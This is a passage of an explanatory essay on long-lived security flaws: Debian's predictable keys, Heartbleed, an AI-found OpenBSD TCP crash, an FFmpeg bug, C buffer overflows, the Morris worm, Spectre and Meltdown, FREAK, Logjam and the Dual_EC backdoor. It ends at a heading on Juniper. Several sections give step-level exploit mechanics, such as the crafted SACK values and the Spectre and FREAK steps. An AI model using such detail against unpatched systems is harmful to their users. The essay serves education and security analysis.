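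AI-assisted search has undermined the assumption that this rate would stay roughly the same. Between 2002 and 2016, few people had the skills to find such vulnerabilities. With AI systems, many more people can search the same programs, and those using similar models are likely to find some of the same flaws. OpenAI reports that its tool Codex Security independently identified the code patterns behind four of six vulnerabilities fixed in a 2026 release of dnsmasq, a small networking program. This is the company's own account of one program, so it isn't enough to calculate a new yearly rate.

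Even a moderate increase in the yearly rate of discovery would make a large difference to anyone keeping flaws secret. At 5.7% a year, about three-quarters of a collection would still be secret after five years. At 30%, a figure chosen only for illustration, about one-sixth would be.

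## Why do reviewers and testers miss flaws for years?

A flaw can survive for years because the software appears to work. Users have nothing to report, the tests pass, and a reviewer may read the faulty lines and find each one reasonable. Debian's version of OpenSSL, OpenSSL itself, OpenBSD and the video library FFmpeg contained such flaws for about two years or longer, although anyone could read their source code.

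### Debian's predictable keys

In May 2006, a Debian developer changed the distribution's copy of OpenSSL to get rid of a warning (Lombard, *Blind trust in valgrind*). From then on, this copy could produce only a tiny number of different encryption keys.

An encryption key is safe only if nobody can guess it, so OpenSSL makes keys from random numbers. It collects unpredictable data, mixes the data into a pool in memory, and draws its random numbers from the pool. Edge (2008), in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects*, shows that the same line of code appeared in two places:

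`MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`

This line appeared in two places. The first mixed new data into the pool. The second ran when a program asked for random numbers, and added whatever that program's memory happened to contain. The memory checker valgrind warned about both lines because both could read memory that nothing had yet filled, and the Debian developer disabled both. OpenSSL didn't need the second line, but without the first, no unpredictable data reached the pool.

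The Debian developer who removed the two lines had first asked about them on OpenSSL's mailing list. In his message, which readers of Edge's article quote, he wrote that the lines caused warnings during debugging and added, "But I have no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator). One person replied in favour of removing them if that helped with debugging, but may have imagined a temporary change on one programmer's machine, since the message did not mention sending the change to Debian's users.

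Ben Laurie of OpenSSL's core team blamed distributors for "fixing" code they did not understand. Edge agreed with some of Laurie's points but thought OpenSSL's developers should have explained the odd lines in the code. One reader asked how anyone can know whether they have understood a bug. That is a fair question in general, but this developer had openly said he did not know what the change would do, and apparently nobody on either side followed up.

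Only the process ID, a number the operating system gives each running program, still varied from key to key. On ordinary PCs it went up to 32,767, so there were at most 32,767 possible keys of any one type and length. The security project Metasploit generated them all in advance. It also pointed out that a server usually makes its key while starting up, when process IDs are still below 200, so an attacker might need fewer than 200 guesses.

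Ordinary tests could not reveal this flaw, because a guessable key encrypts and decrypts as well as any other. The flaw shows only when someone compares many keys. If every process ID were equally likely, a tester would have needed a little over 200 keys of the same kind for an even chance of finding two that matched, and few people had any reason to collect that many.

Luciano Bello discovered the problem, and Debian announced it on 13 May 2008 in an advisory by Weimer, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*. Updating OpenSSL did not replace the weak keys it had already made. Many users had registered those keys on machines that had never run Debian, and an attacker could now log in to those machines too. Debian stopped accepting keys for logins to its own servers and reset every password.

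### Heartbleed and the missing length check

OpenSSL's developers introduced the Heartbleed flaw in 2012 and repaired it in April 2014. The flaw was in the heartbeat, a minor feature that two computers use to check that their connection is still open. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back.

For the message `hello`, an honest computer states a length of 5. An attacker could send `hello` and state a length of 60,000. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one, so it copied 60,000 bytes, starting at the h. The reply contained `hello` followed by 59,995 bytes of whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's secret key. The missing line amounted to this:

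`if stated length > actual length, then ignore the message`

The cash machine's programmer made a similar mistake, but the extra digits there overwrote memory, whereas OpenSSL read too much of it. A program that reads too far often keeps running normally, so a fuzzer looking for crashes could miss the OpenSSL flaw, just as it could miss the 9999 backdoor. Normal use did not expose the flaw either, because ordinary software sends the correct length.

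Hemiposterical (2014), a personal blog, pointed out that an attacker might need a thousand reads to get one secret, and would then have to recognise it among data that looked like noise. This was weak protection, because an attacker could repeat the request as often as they liked. According to Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, the flaw affected about 18% of websites that used HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic.

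Very few people maintained OpenSSL. In *Free Can Make You Bleed*, jones_supa quotes John Walsh's estimate that its one full-time developer and its part-time volunteers amounted to perhaps two full-time people. They had to write, maintain, test and review 500,000 lines of code. Any large company that relied on OpenSSL could have paid someone to review it, but could also assume that somebody else already had. Even a reviewer with plenty of time can easily overlook a missing check, because there is no wrong line to notice.

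### How one number passed two contradictory tests

The OpenBSD flaw was in code for TCP, the rules most internet connections use to deliver data completely and in order. TCP numbers every byte, and the receiver reports what has arrived. Suppose bytes 1,000 to 1,999 get lost and bytes 2,000 to 2,999 arrive. With a feature called selective acknowledgement, the receiver can report the later block separately, so the sender resends only the missing bytes. OpenBSD added this feature in 1998.

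The sending computer keeps a list of the gaps, here a single gap from 1,000 up to 2,000. Each new report can delete a gap, shrink it, or add another, which OpenBSD attaches to the last gap in the list. If one report deletes the only gap and also adds a new one, there is no last gap to attach it to, so OpenBSD writes to an empty memory address and the whole machine crashes. Anthropic's AI model found this vulnerability, which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*.

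A report deletes the whole gap only if its block starts at or before 1,000, and adds a new gap only if its block starts after 3,000, where the data reported so far ends. Doing both looks impossible, because no ordinary number meets both conditions.

TCP's numbers are not quite ordinary, though. They have 32 bits, so after 4,294,967,295 they start again at 0. To find out whether *a* comes before *b*, OpenBSD calculates *a* − *b* and checks whether the result is negative, using this test from OpenBSD's *tcp_seq.h*:

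`(int)(a - b) < 0`

The result also has only 32 bits, and the computer treats any value from 2,147,483,648 upwards as negative by subtracting 4,294,967,296 from it. This keeps the comparison correct near the point where the numbers restart. For example, if *a* is 4,294,967,290 and *b* is 10, the difference is 4,294,967,280. This becomes −16, which correctly shows that *a* is 16 bytes before *b*. Programmers had relied on this test for decades. It already appears in *tcp_seq.h* (1981), an early version of the same file.

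The test works as long as the two numbers are less than half the full range apart, which is always true of legitimate traffic. But OpenBSD checked only whether the end of a reported block was plausible and didn't check the start, so an attacker could report a block that started at 2,147,486,148 and ended at 2,200.

| Test | Subtraction | Result in 32 bits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the block end after it starts? | 2,200 − 2,147,486,148 | 2,147,483,348 | Yes, so OpenBSD accepts it |
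| Does it start at or before 1,000? | 2,147,486,148 − 1,000 | −2,147,482,148 | Yes |
| Does it end at or after 2,000? | 2,200 − 2,000 | 200 | Yes, so OpenBSD deletes the gap |
| Is 3,000 before its start? | 3,000 − 2,147,486,148 | −2,147,483,148 | Yes, so OpenBSD adds a gap and crashes |

The numbers wrap around like those on a clock face, and the subtraction always measures the shorter way round. The attacker's number is almost exactly opposite the real data, so the shorter way to it is backwards from 1,000 but forwards from 3,000.

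Random testing would almost never find such a block. Suppose a fuzzer had already set up a connection with exactly this gap and then tried random start and end values. Only 500,500 of the roughly 18 billion billion possible pairs would crash the machine, or about one in 37 trillion. A tester who tried extreme values would have better odds, but would need a reason to try them here.

In 2019, *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD*, by Plevinsky and Vainshtein of Check Point Research, reported a different flaw in the same function. An attacker could make the list of gaps so long that handling it slowed the machine down, and OpenBSD responded by limiting the list to 128 gaps. Check Point Research published the lines that add a gap, including a programmer's comment that the last gap is "not NULL", meaning that it exists. The crash happened only when the list was empty, but the researchers were investigating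 what happened when it became too long.

OpenBSD (2026) fixed the flaw in March by adding two checks, one on the block's start and one on whether a last gap exists. The reassuring comment is still beside the second check. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, notes that the developers classed this as a reliability fix, and thinks the crash has probably never happened in practice. Carlini and colleagues are more worried, because an attacker could crash a machine repeatedly and might bring down a company's network.

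Anthropic calls the bug 27 years old, counting from 1998, but the complete vulnerability may be younger. A copy of OpenBSD's *tcp_input.c* from December 2000 already contains the code that crashes. However, it also checks the block's start, which would normally have led it to reject the block in the table. A differently constructed packet might still have got through, so this copy doesn't show whether the vulnerability was already complete.

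### A video frame with 65,536 slices

FFmpeg decodes video for browsers, phones and streaming services. Carlini and colleagues trace one of its flaws to 2003, when developers added support for the H.264 video format, but say the flaw became a vulnerability only in 2010.

H.264 divides each picture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edges between blocks, it sometimes uses pixels from a neighbouring block, but only if both belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of every block's slice number. Before decoding starts, it fills the table with −1, a common way to mark an entry as empty.

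Each entry in the table has 16 bits and cannot hold a negative number, so −1 becomes 65,535, the largest number that fits. This causes no trouble as long as no real slice has that number, and ordinary videos use only a handful of slices per picture. But FFmpeg numbers slices from 0 with a separate 32-bit counter and sets no upper limit, so an attacker can make a picture with 65,536 slices, the last of which is number 65,535. For a block at the edge of that slice, FFmpeg compares 65,535 with the "empty" mark beside it, finds that they match, and treats a block that does not exist as a neighbour. It then writes outside the memory set aside for the picture, and the program crashes.

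Programmers often use −1 for "empty", and 16 bits are plenty for numbering the slices in any normal video. A reviewer checking either choice separately would have had no reason to object. In 2010, developers reorganised the code, and the confusion between 65,535 as "empty" and 65,535 as a slice number became dangerous, though Carlini and colleagues do not explain which change was responsible. A reviewer in 2010 who looked only at the new lines would not have seen the old assumption, and someone who had approved the code in 2003 had no reason to read it again.

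FFmpeg is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs. PiunikaWeb (2026) repeats Anthropic's claim that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the flaw. Many testing tools record which lines have run, and by that measure the line was covered after the first video. But the line fails only for one slice number, which the tests evidently never reached.

Such a picture would also be unusually large. If every slice has at least one 256-pixel block of its own, 65,536 slices need nearly 17 million pixels, about twice as many as a 4K film frame. Fuzzers usually work with small files because they can try more of them in the same time.

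The practical danger was modest. Carlini and colleagues think the flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place. Theirs is the only detailed account, and it comes from Anthropic, the company that sells the AI model. But FFmpeg's developers accepted the patches and publicly thanked Anthropic for them.

### Do enough eyes make all bugs shallow?

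"Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" is the best-known argument for the safety of open-source software. The programmer Eric Raymond made it in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999) and called it Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond also argues more carefully that if a project has enough testers and developers, somebody will quickly identify almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

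Torvalds added that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who fixes it, and that finding it is harder. These four flaws support him, since the repairs were small once people knew about them. OpenBSD needed two extra conditions, and Debian mainly had to restore a line it had disabled. Raymond was wrong about these flaws only in expecting people to find them "quickly".

His explanation for the law, that more users find more bugs because they use a program in more different ways, holds only for bugs that people run into by accident. A million more people watching films with FFmpeg would not have played one with a frame of 65,536 slices, because someone has to construct such a frame on purpose. An attacker who did so would not report the bug.

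Raymond also argued that if the law were false, a system as complex as Linux should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. Linux's survival is reasonable evidence about bugs that interfere with a system's work, but weak evidence about security flaws, because a server with a guessable key can run perfectly for years. In the Linux kernel, vulnerabilities seem to last much longer than ordinary bugs.

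Coding Horror describes Heartbleed as a turning point for Linus's Law. The law's defenders reply that it did not fail, because too few people were looking. *Are All Bugs Shallow?*, from the software security company Mend, blames the way open-source projects are maintained. This is a good answer for Heartbleed, because few people worked on OpenSSL, but it makes the law hard to test. Nobody can say in advance how many reviewers are enough, and afterwards any old flaw can count as proof that there were too few. The reply is also less convincing for OpenBSD, whose developers are known for their attention to security. Outside experts had even published the faulty OpenBSD lines without seeing the fault.

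Raymond's better defence is that people bring different tools and habits to a problem, so a bug can be hard for most of them to find but easy for one. On this reading, the variety of reviewers matters more than their number. The AI model that found the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws could count as a new kind of reviewer, and it could search those programs because their source code was public.

Defenders of open source also say that its auditing worked with Heartbleed, since people did find the flaw. A commenter on the blog mathbabe (2014) compared this to saying that the Titanic's lifeboats had worked. The comparison is fair from the point of view of people whose passwords were exposed for two years, but it doesn't show that closed software would have protected them better. According to Coding Horror, public code is still likely to get more review than code that only ten employees can see. Four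 flaws in open-source programs can't settle that without closed programs for comparison.

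## When have ordinary design choices created security failures?

Ordinary design choices have caused some of the most widespread security failures in computing. C's designers stopped storing the length of each piece of text, which made buffer overflows easy to write by accident. A student gave a self-copying program a rule to help it survive, and the copies overloaded machines across the United States. Processor makers made chips run instructions early to save time, which exposed data in correctly written programs.

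### C strings and their missing length

A string is a piece of text in a program's memory. In C, the string `1234` takes up five bytes, one for each digit and a zero byte to mark the end. C doesn't store the string's length, so a program that needs it has to count the bytes until it reaches the zero byte.

C took this design from B, an earlier Bell Labs language. B's ancestor, BCPL, stored a count at the start of each string. Ritchie, who designed C, later explained that B dropped the count because it had to fit into a single byte, which limited the length of a string, and because the designers had found a marker at the end more convenient.

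Copying a string in C can be dangerous because the basic copying routine receives the addresses of the text and its destination, but not the size of the destination. It copies until it reaches the zero that marks the end of the text, and if the text is too long for the destination, it overwrites whatever comes next in memory.

The developers of Multics also considered BCPL, but chose PL/I. Karger and Schell explain that a PL/I programmer must give every string a maximum length, and the compiled program cuts off or pads the text to fit. A cash machine written in PL/I would have shortened the thief's 12341234 to 1234, leaving the card's PIN intact. Karger and Schell conclude that writing an overflow in PL/I would take hard work, as would avoiding one in C.

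In November 1988, an attack exploited finger, a small server that many Unix machines ran to give out information such as a user's full name and office. The server reserved 512 bytes for each request and read the request with `gets`, a standard C routine that reads to the end of the line, however long it is. Seeley explains in *A Tour of the Worm* (1989) that the attacking program sent 536 bytes. The extra 24 bytes replaced the address of the instruction the processor would go to when the server finished. The new address pointed into the request itself, so the processor ran the machine instructions there, which started a command line.

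On Multics, the hardware as well as the language would have hindered this attack. The processor could block data from being run as instructions, and an overflow could not cross from one memory segment into another. The stack, which holds these return addresses, also grew in the opposite direction, so an overflow would usually have overwritten unused memory instead of the return address the attacker wanted to change.

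Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics security problems. This evidence is limited, because far fewer people attacked Multics than attacked software written in C. But PL/I is a convincing explanation for the lack of overflows, because its compiler enforces the limit on a buffer's length even when the programmer forgets it. PL/I did not make Multics secure, since Karger and Schell took control of the system through other flaws.

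People knew about the danger long before 1988. James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force described an attack that overwrote memory through a missing check. In *The Internet Worm*, Spafford (1989) complained that experienced C programmers understood the problem with `gets` and similar routines but kept using them, and that the forthcoming C standard would include them. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) says that `gets` existed for compatibility with older programs and that nobody should have needed it after 1979.

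Seeley describes an earlier warning about finger. In May 1988, students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, apparently broke in through a similar overflow in the finger program. The system administrator there noticed that the server had the same problem, but Berkeley, which distributed the software, apparently never recorded a report. The C standard did not drop `gets` until 2011.

The original choice fits what Merton called error. Karger and Schell say that developers wrongly concluded that security mattered less on minicomputers and single-user machines, and the assumption persisted after those machines were no longer isolated. Keeping `gets` in the standard after 1988 is closer to Merton's "immediacy of interest", because removing it would have immediately broken existing programs. Although nobody in the early 1970s could have predicted how widely C would be used, it was foreseeable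 that programmers would forget to check lengths, and PL/I offered a working alternative.

### What it costs to move away from C

Overflows are one kind of memory error, a bug in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not. Heartbleed was also a memory error. In 2020, Chromium's developers reported that about 70% of its serious security bugs were memory errors.

*Memory-safe* languages prevent most of these errors. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects many programs that might misuse memory, and it adds checks that stop a program before it reads or writes past the end of a buffer. Programmers can bypass some of these protections in sections marked `unsafe`, which operating systems need for tasks such as controlling hardware.

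Google has published the most detailed figures on the effect of changing languages. Memory errors made up more than 70% of the vulnerabilities in its Android operating system each year from 2019 to 2021. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share had fallen below 20% in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the lower share does not just reflect an increase in other kinds of flaw. The percentages cover all Android vulnerabilities, so they are not directly comparable with Chromium's figure for serious ones.

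Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in Rust and leaving much of the old code in place. That approach works if most vulnerabilities are in recent code. Consistent with this, Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerable code tends to be younger than the code around it.

Vander Stoep also claims that Rust has reduced the density of memory vulnerabilities more than a thousandfold. Google had found one potential vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The exact ratio is uncertain because it is based on a single Rust case and people have had much longer to search the older code. But Android's Rust code would have to contain about 5,000 such flaws to match the density in C and C++, so a large improvement seems very likely.

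Before release, Google fixed the one potential vulnerability, a buffer overflow in a program for reading images. Attackers could not have exploited it on phones that used Android's default memory manager, which surrounds large blocks of memory with areas that programs cannot access. The overflow ran into one of these areas and caused a crash, which helped the developers find the bug.

Using Rust may even have saved Google time. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes only about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Google compared changes by its own Android developers, many of whom use both languages, but teams may still have chosen Rust for easier projects. The figures also provide little information about the work of rewriting old code, which is where many projects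 would have to start. Switching languages would not have prevented Debian's predictable keys, because the code that produced them handled memory correctly.

### Why one in seven was too many

The program that attacked finger was the Morris worm. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released it on 2 November 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, he wanted to show that security on computer networks was weak. Besides the flaw in finger, the worm used a debugging feature in the mail program sendmail, guessed passwords, and exploited machines that let users of other machines log in without a password.

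Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention, so he did not want many copies on the same machine. Each new copy was supposed to check whether the worm was already there. But an administrator could protect a machine by making it falsely answer "yes", so Morris made the worm ignore the answer one time in seven.

Analysts who took the worm apart found that each new copy had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check for other copies. A copy that skipped the check never quit to make way for another, and Spafford called these copies "immortal". The court's account is slightly different. It says the worm copied itself every seventh time it received a "yes" to the check.

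A simple model shows why this was so damaging. Suppose that every machine within reach already has one immortal copy, and that each copy sends a new one to another infected machine *r* times an hour. One in seven of the new copies is immortal and starts sending out copies of its own. If we ignore the other six, the average number on each machine after *t* hours is

*N*(*t*) = e^(*rt*/7)

With *r* = 12, the number doubles about every 24 minutes. According to Seeley's timeline, a large machine at the University of Utah was first infected at 8:49 p.m. Pacific time. Its load, the average number of jobs running or waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of the evening. It reached 5 at 9:21 and 16 at 10:01, so it also doubled about every 24 minutes. Five minutes later, the machine had reached its limit of 100 active processes and was unusable. The close match is partly luck,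 because the value of *r* is assumed and other faults in the worm added to the load.

Morris could hardly have found a rate that both defeated false answers and kept the worm unobtrusive. At one in 70, copies would have built up more slowly, but the model still gives about 60 per machine after a day. The court noted that shutting down a machine killed the worm, and that this typically happened every week or two. To have only about three copies after a week, Morris would have needed a rate of roughly one in 2,000. But a machine with a false "yes" would then have stayed clean for about a week on average, so the rule would have given the worm little protection against the trick.

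The design had other mistakes besides the rate. Copies that lost the check went through several rounds of attacking other machines and guessing passwords before they quit. New copies had no record of which machines earlier copies had infected, so they kept attacking the same ones. Eichin and Rochlis also describe timing faults. If several copies arrived at once, only one could set itself up to answer later arrivals, and the rest carried on without ever checking again. A slow machine could interrupt the check and create more permanent copies, which slowed the machine further.

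Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overload, while Seeley treated it as one of several causes. The code is compatible with both views, since the rule alone would eventually have overloaded machines, but the timing faults could have done so without it.

### The worm's reach and Morris's responsibility

The usual estimate that the worm infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, began as a guess. Eichin and Rochlis recall MIT staff telling a television crew that the internet had 60,000 machines and that perhaps 10% of MIT's own 2,000 were infected. Some journalists explained that they had applied that percentage to the whole internet, while others reported only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

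GAO, the congressional audit office, repeated the number more cautiously. Its *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) said the worm had "reportedly" infected up to 6,000 computers. Seeley wrote only of "hundreds or thousands". The worm could infect only two types of computer running versions of Berkeley Unix, so MIT's share may not have been typical. The true number could easily have been much smaller or somewhat larger.

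The worm mainly caused lost computer time and the work of removing it, which the court put at between $200 and more than $53,000 for each site. It did not delete or alter anyone's files. When Morris realised what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, who sent an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm. The message was stuck for almost two days because administrators had shut down a mail gateway to keep the worm out.

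Morris's lawyers argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause a loss. The appeals court ruled that the government had to prove only that he intended to enter the computers without permission. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

In Merton's terms, this was mostly error rather than ignorance. Morris knew that too many copies could build up and had written the check to prevent it, but he misjudged how often the copies would meet. Spafford warned in 1989 against assuming that the worm was a harmless experiment, because it had no way to stop itself and was designed to avoid capture. But even if Morris meant no harm, he could realistically have foreseen the failure. In 1982, John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox had described a well-intentioned worm that went wrong overnight and crashed machines across their research centre. A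 trial on a few isolated computers would probably have shown Morris the same danger.

### When the processor guesses

In the cases of the C language and the worm, the fault was in software that someone could read. In January 2018, researchers announced two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that exploited the way processors save time. The attacks could therefore steal data even from programs without mistakes.

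Fetching a number from main memory can take a processor hundreds of times as long as a simple calculation. To avoid waiting, the processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache. It also predicts what the program will do next and starts on those instructions early, which is called *speculative execution*. The predictions are usually right, so the work is already done when the program needs it. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and continues as if it had never run those instructions. Most fast processors in personal computers have depended on speculative execution since the mid-1990s.

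The discarded work can still leave a trace in the cache. Suppose that a program contains this line:

`if x < length, then read item x and use its value to look up an entry in a table`

The check is correct, and a program without speculation would never read past the last item. One form of Spectre gets around it as follows:

1. The attacker repeatedly supplies valid values of *x*, so that the processor comes to expect that the check will succeed.
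2. The attacker then supplies an *x* far beyond the last item. The value of `length` is not in the cache, so the processor starts to fetch it and meanwhile guesses that the check will succeed.
3. It reads the byte at position *x*, which might be part of a password. Suppose the byte is 83. The processor looks up entry 83 in the table, which brings that entry into the cache.
4. The value of `length` arrives, and the processor discards both results. Entry 83 stays in the cache.
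5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the table's 256 possible entries. Entry 83 arrives much faster than the others, so the secret byte was 83.

The attacker can repeat these steps to read a whole password one byte at a time. The program contains the kind of length check that OpenSSL lacked before Heartbleed, but the processor reads the secret before it completes the check.

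Meltdown was a more direct attack that worked on most Intel processors of the time and a few others. An ordinary program requested data from the operating system's memory, which it was not allowed to read. The processor eventually blocked the request, but only after using the data in a few further instructions, which left a similar trace in the cache.

The leak was a covert channel through the shared cache. Reviewers could not have found it by checking a program against the processor's manual. The manual describes the values that instructions produce, which were correct, but does not specify how long the instructions take.

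### The price of the repairs

Operating systems stopped Meltdown by hiding almost all of their own memory from ordinary programs, which added work each time a program made a request to the operating system. Dave Hansen of Intel, who worked on the Linux fix, gave 5% as a typical slowdown and about 30% as the worst he had seen, in a networking test that made such requests constantly. Later processors included a hardware fix.

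Spectre was harder to stop because the problem was the guessing itself, which nobody wanted to give up. Developers added instructions that prevent speculation at dangerous points, but they had to find those points first. Browser makers were especially worried, since any web page can run code on a visitor's computer. They made the clocks available to web pages less precise, and Google's Chrome began to run different websites in separate processes, which used about 10 to 13% more memory. In January 2018, Intel asked customers to stop installing one of its Spectre updates because it was making computers restart unexpectedly.

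New variants have continued to appear. In January 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Ruhr University Bochum described two attacks, SLAP and FLOP, on recent Apple processors. These chips guess the address of the data a program will need next, and some also guess the data itself. A malicious web page could use wrong guesses to read information from other sites.

In May 2025, a group at ETH Zurich found a way around one of Intel's defences, which was supposed to keep guesses the processor learned from ordinary programs separate from those it used for the operating system. The processor recorded each guess after a slight delay, and if it switched to the operating system before then, it could record a program's guess as the operating system's. Intel's repair slowed one generation of processors by up to 2.7%. In September, researchers at the same university described VMScape, an attack in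 which a customer renting part of a shared server could read secrets from the software that manages the server. It affected several generations of AMD processors and some older Intel ones.

Merton's *ignorance* fits the original design best. By 2005, researchers had recovered encryption keys by timing the cache, and textbooks on processor design explained speculation, but apparently nobody had published a way to combine the two before 2017. In July of that year, the researcher Anders Fogh reported a failed attempt to read the operating system's memory through speculation. Other groups were succeeding at about the same time. The designers of the 1990s could have asked what discarded instructions leave behind, but it is hard to blame them for missing an attack that took specialists another two decades to work out.

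Designers of processors after 2018 don't have that excuse. Apple's M3, its first laptop chip known to predict the contents of memory, came out in 2023. By then, every processor designer knew that wrong predictions could leak data. Apple may have believed that this kind of prediction was safe, which would be an error in Merton's sense. Or it may have accepted some risk in return for speed, like the engineer who added a service menu to the cash machine.

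## When has deliberately weakened security harmed the people it was meant to protect?

Governments have repeatedly weakened security, or left it weak, so that their own agencies could read other people's communications. Outsiders then exploited the same weaknesses, altered them, or stole the tools for using them. The victims included citizens of the countries responsible and, in Greece, the prime minister. Critics had predicted most of these results years earlier.

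### Export-grade cryptography

In the early 1990s, the US government regulated strong encryption as a weapon. American companies could generally sell encryption software abroad only if its keys were short enough for intelligence agencies to break, while US customers could buy stronger versions. The usual limits were 40 bits for the key that encrypts the traffic and 512 bits for the RSA keys that two computers use to agree on that key.

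A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer testing a million a second can try them all in less than two weeks. In 1996, seven cryptographers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, warned that 40 bits gave almost no protection and recommended at least 75. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Researchers first found the primes for a 512-bit key in 1999.

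The US relaxed its rules in 2000, but many servers continued to support the weak "export-grade" modes of TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) explains why experts considered these modes harmless. A modern browser and server were supposed to choose strong encryption even if the server also supported the weak kind. Experts also thought that almost no servers supported it and that an attacker would have to factor a new 512-bit key for every connection.

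All of this turned out to be wrong. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017), in *A Messy State of the Union*, describe an attack called FREAK, which researchers announced in March 2015:

1. A browser asks for an ordinary RSA connection. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a café's Wi-Fi, intercepts the request and asks the server for an export-grade connection instead.
2. The server sends a 512-bit key, with a signature that proves the key is genuine.
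3. The attacker passes the key on to the browser. The browser never asked for a short key and should reject it, but because of a bug in several widely used encryption libraries, it uses the short key in place of the site's full-size one.
4. The browser encrypts the connection's secret with the short key. The attacker, who has already factored that key, can now read and change the traffic.

The attacker had time to factor the key because many servers created one export-grade key at startup and reused it for days. The researchers factored such keys within hours on computers rented from Amazon. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that breaking the key of the NSA's website cost about $100.

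Estimates of how many servers supported export-grade RSA depend on which servers were counted. Beurdouche and colleagues cite a scan in which more than 25% of all HTTPS servers supported it. Heaton (2015) gives 36.7% for sites whose certificates the major browsers trusted, and Heninger, in the slides *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, lists about 10% of popular sites as at risk from FREAK.

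A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. FREAK needed a bug in the browser, but Logjam exploited a flaw in TLS itself. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, another way for two computers to agree on a secret. The computers share a prime *p* and a number *g*. One chooses a secret number *a* and sends *g*^*a* mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *g*^*a* by *p*. The other chooses a secret number *b* and sends *g*^*b* mod *p*. Both can then calculate the shared secret, *g*^(*ab*) mod *p*.

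With *p* = 11, *g* = 2 and the secrets 3 and 4, the computers send 8 and 5, and both compute 4. An eavesdropper has to work out which power of 2 leaves the remainder 8 when divided by 11. Finding it is easy for 11 but extremely hard for a prime with hundreds of digits. The export rules limited the prime to 512 bits, or about 155 digits.

A server's signature covered the short prime but not the mode it belonged to, so an attacker could pass the prime off as part of an ordinary connection. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that 8.4% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable, and that 92% of those used one of two primes. Most of an attacker's work depends only on the prime, so it can be reused against every site that shares that prime. After a week of calculations for each prime, the researchers could break a single connection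 in about 70 seconds.

The documented uses of FREAK and Logjam were the researchers' own demonstrations, so the known harm is that people were left vulnerable, not that their data was stolen. Those people included Americans with modern browsers, whose security the export rules were never meant to weaken. Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, blames the regulations for weakening the protocol's design. Developers share some of the blame, since they had 15 years to remove the old modes.

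Critics had foreseen that short keys would be easy to break, and they had anticipated part of the FREAK attack. In the 1990s, David Wagner and Bruce Schneier described an attack on an earlier version of the protocol that confused one kind of key exchange with another. But the reasons people gave for ignoring the old modes suggest that few expected them to endanger users of strong encryption.

### A random number generator with a hidden multiplier

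Dual_EC is a random number generator that the NSA designed and NIST published as a standard in 2006. Encryption software needs such generators to make keys. Dual_EC has a secret number, called its state, and combines it with two public constants, *P* and *Q*, to calculate an output and the next state.

Suppose the constants were the ordinary numbers *P* = 21 and *Q* = 7. If the state is 5, the output is 5 × 7 = 35 and the next state is 5 × 21 = 105. Someone who knows that *P* is 3 × *Q* can multiply the output by 3 to get the next state, 105, and then calculate all the generator's later outputs.

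With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the 3 by dividing *P* by *Q*. Dual_EC instead uses points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but nobody has published a practical way to reverse it. If *d* is the hidden multiplier and *s* the state, the trick works in the same way:

*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

Whoever creates the constants can choose *d* first and calculate *Q* from it. Everyone else sees only *P* and *Q* and can't recover *d*. The real generator leaves out two of the 32 bytes the attacker needs, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

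Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly warned about this in 2007. They said that whoever chose *Q* could have the multiplier, but did not claim that anybody did. The standard's default *Q* came from the NSA, and according to Cryptography Engineering (2015), nobody outside the agency has worked out how the NSA made it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strongly suggested that the NSA had built in the weakness on purpose, and NIST withdrew its recommendation.

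ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) points out that Dual_EC was also much slower and more complicated than other generators, which makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. The NSA's term for a weakness that only it can use is NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Dual_EC fits that description as long as nobody else learns *d* or replaces *Q*.

### How someone changed Juniper's constant

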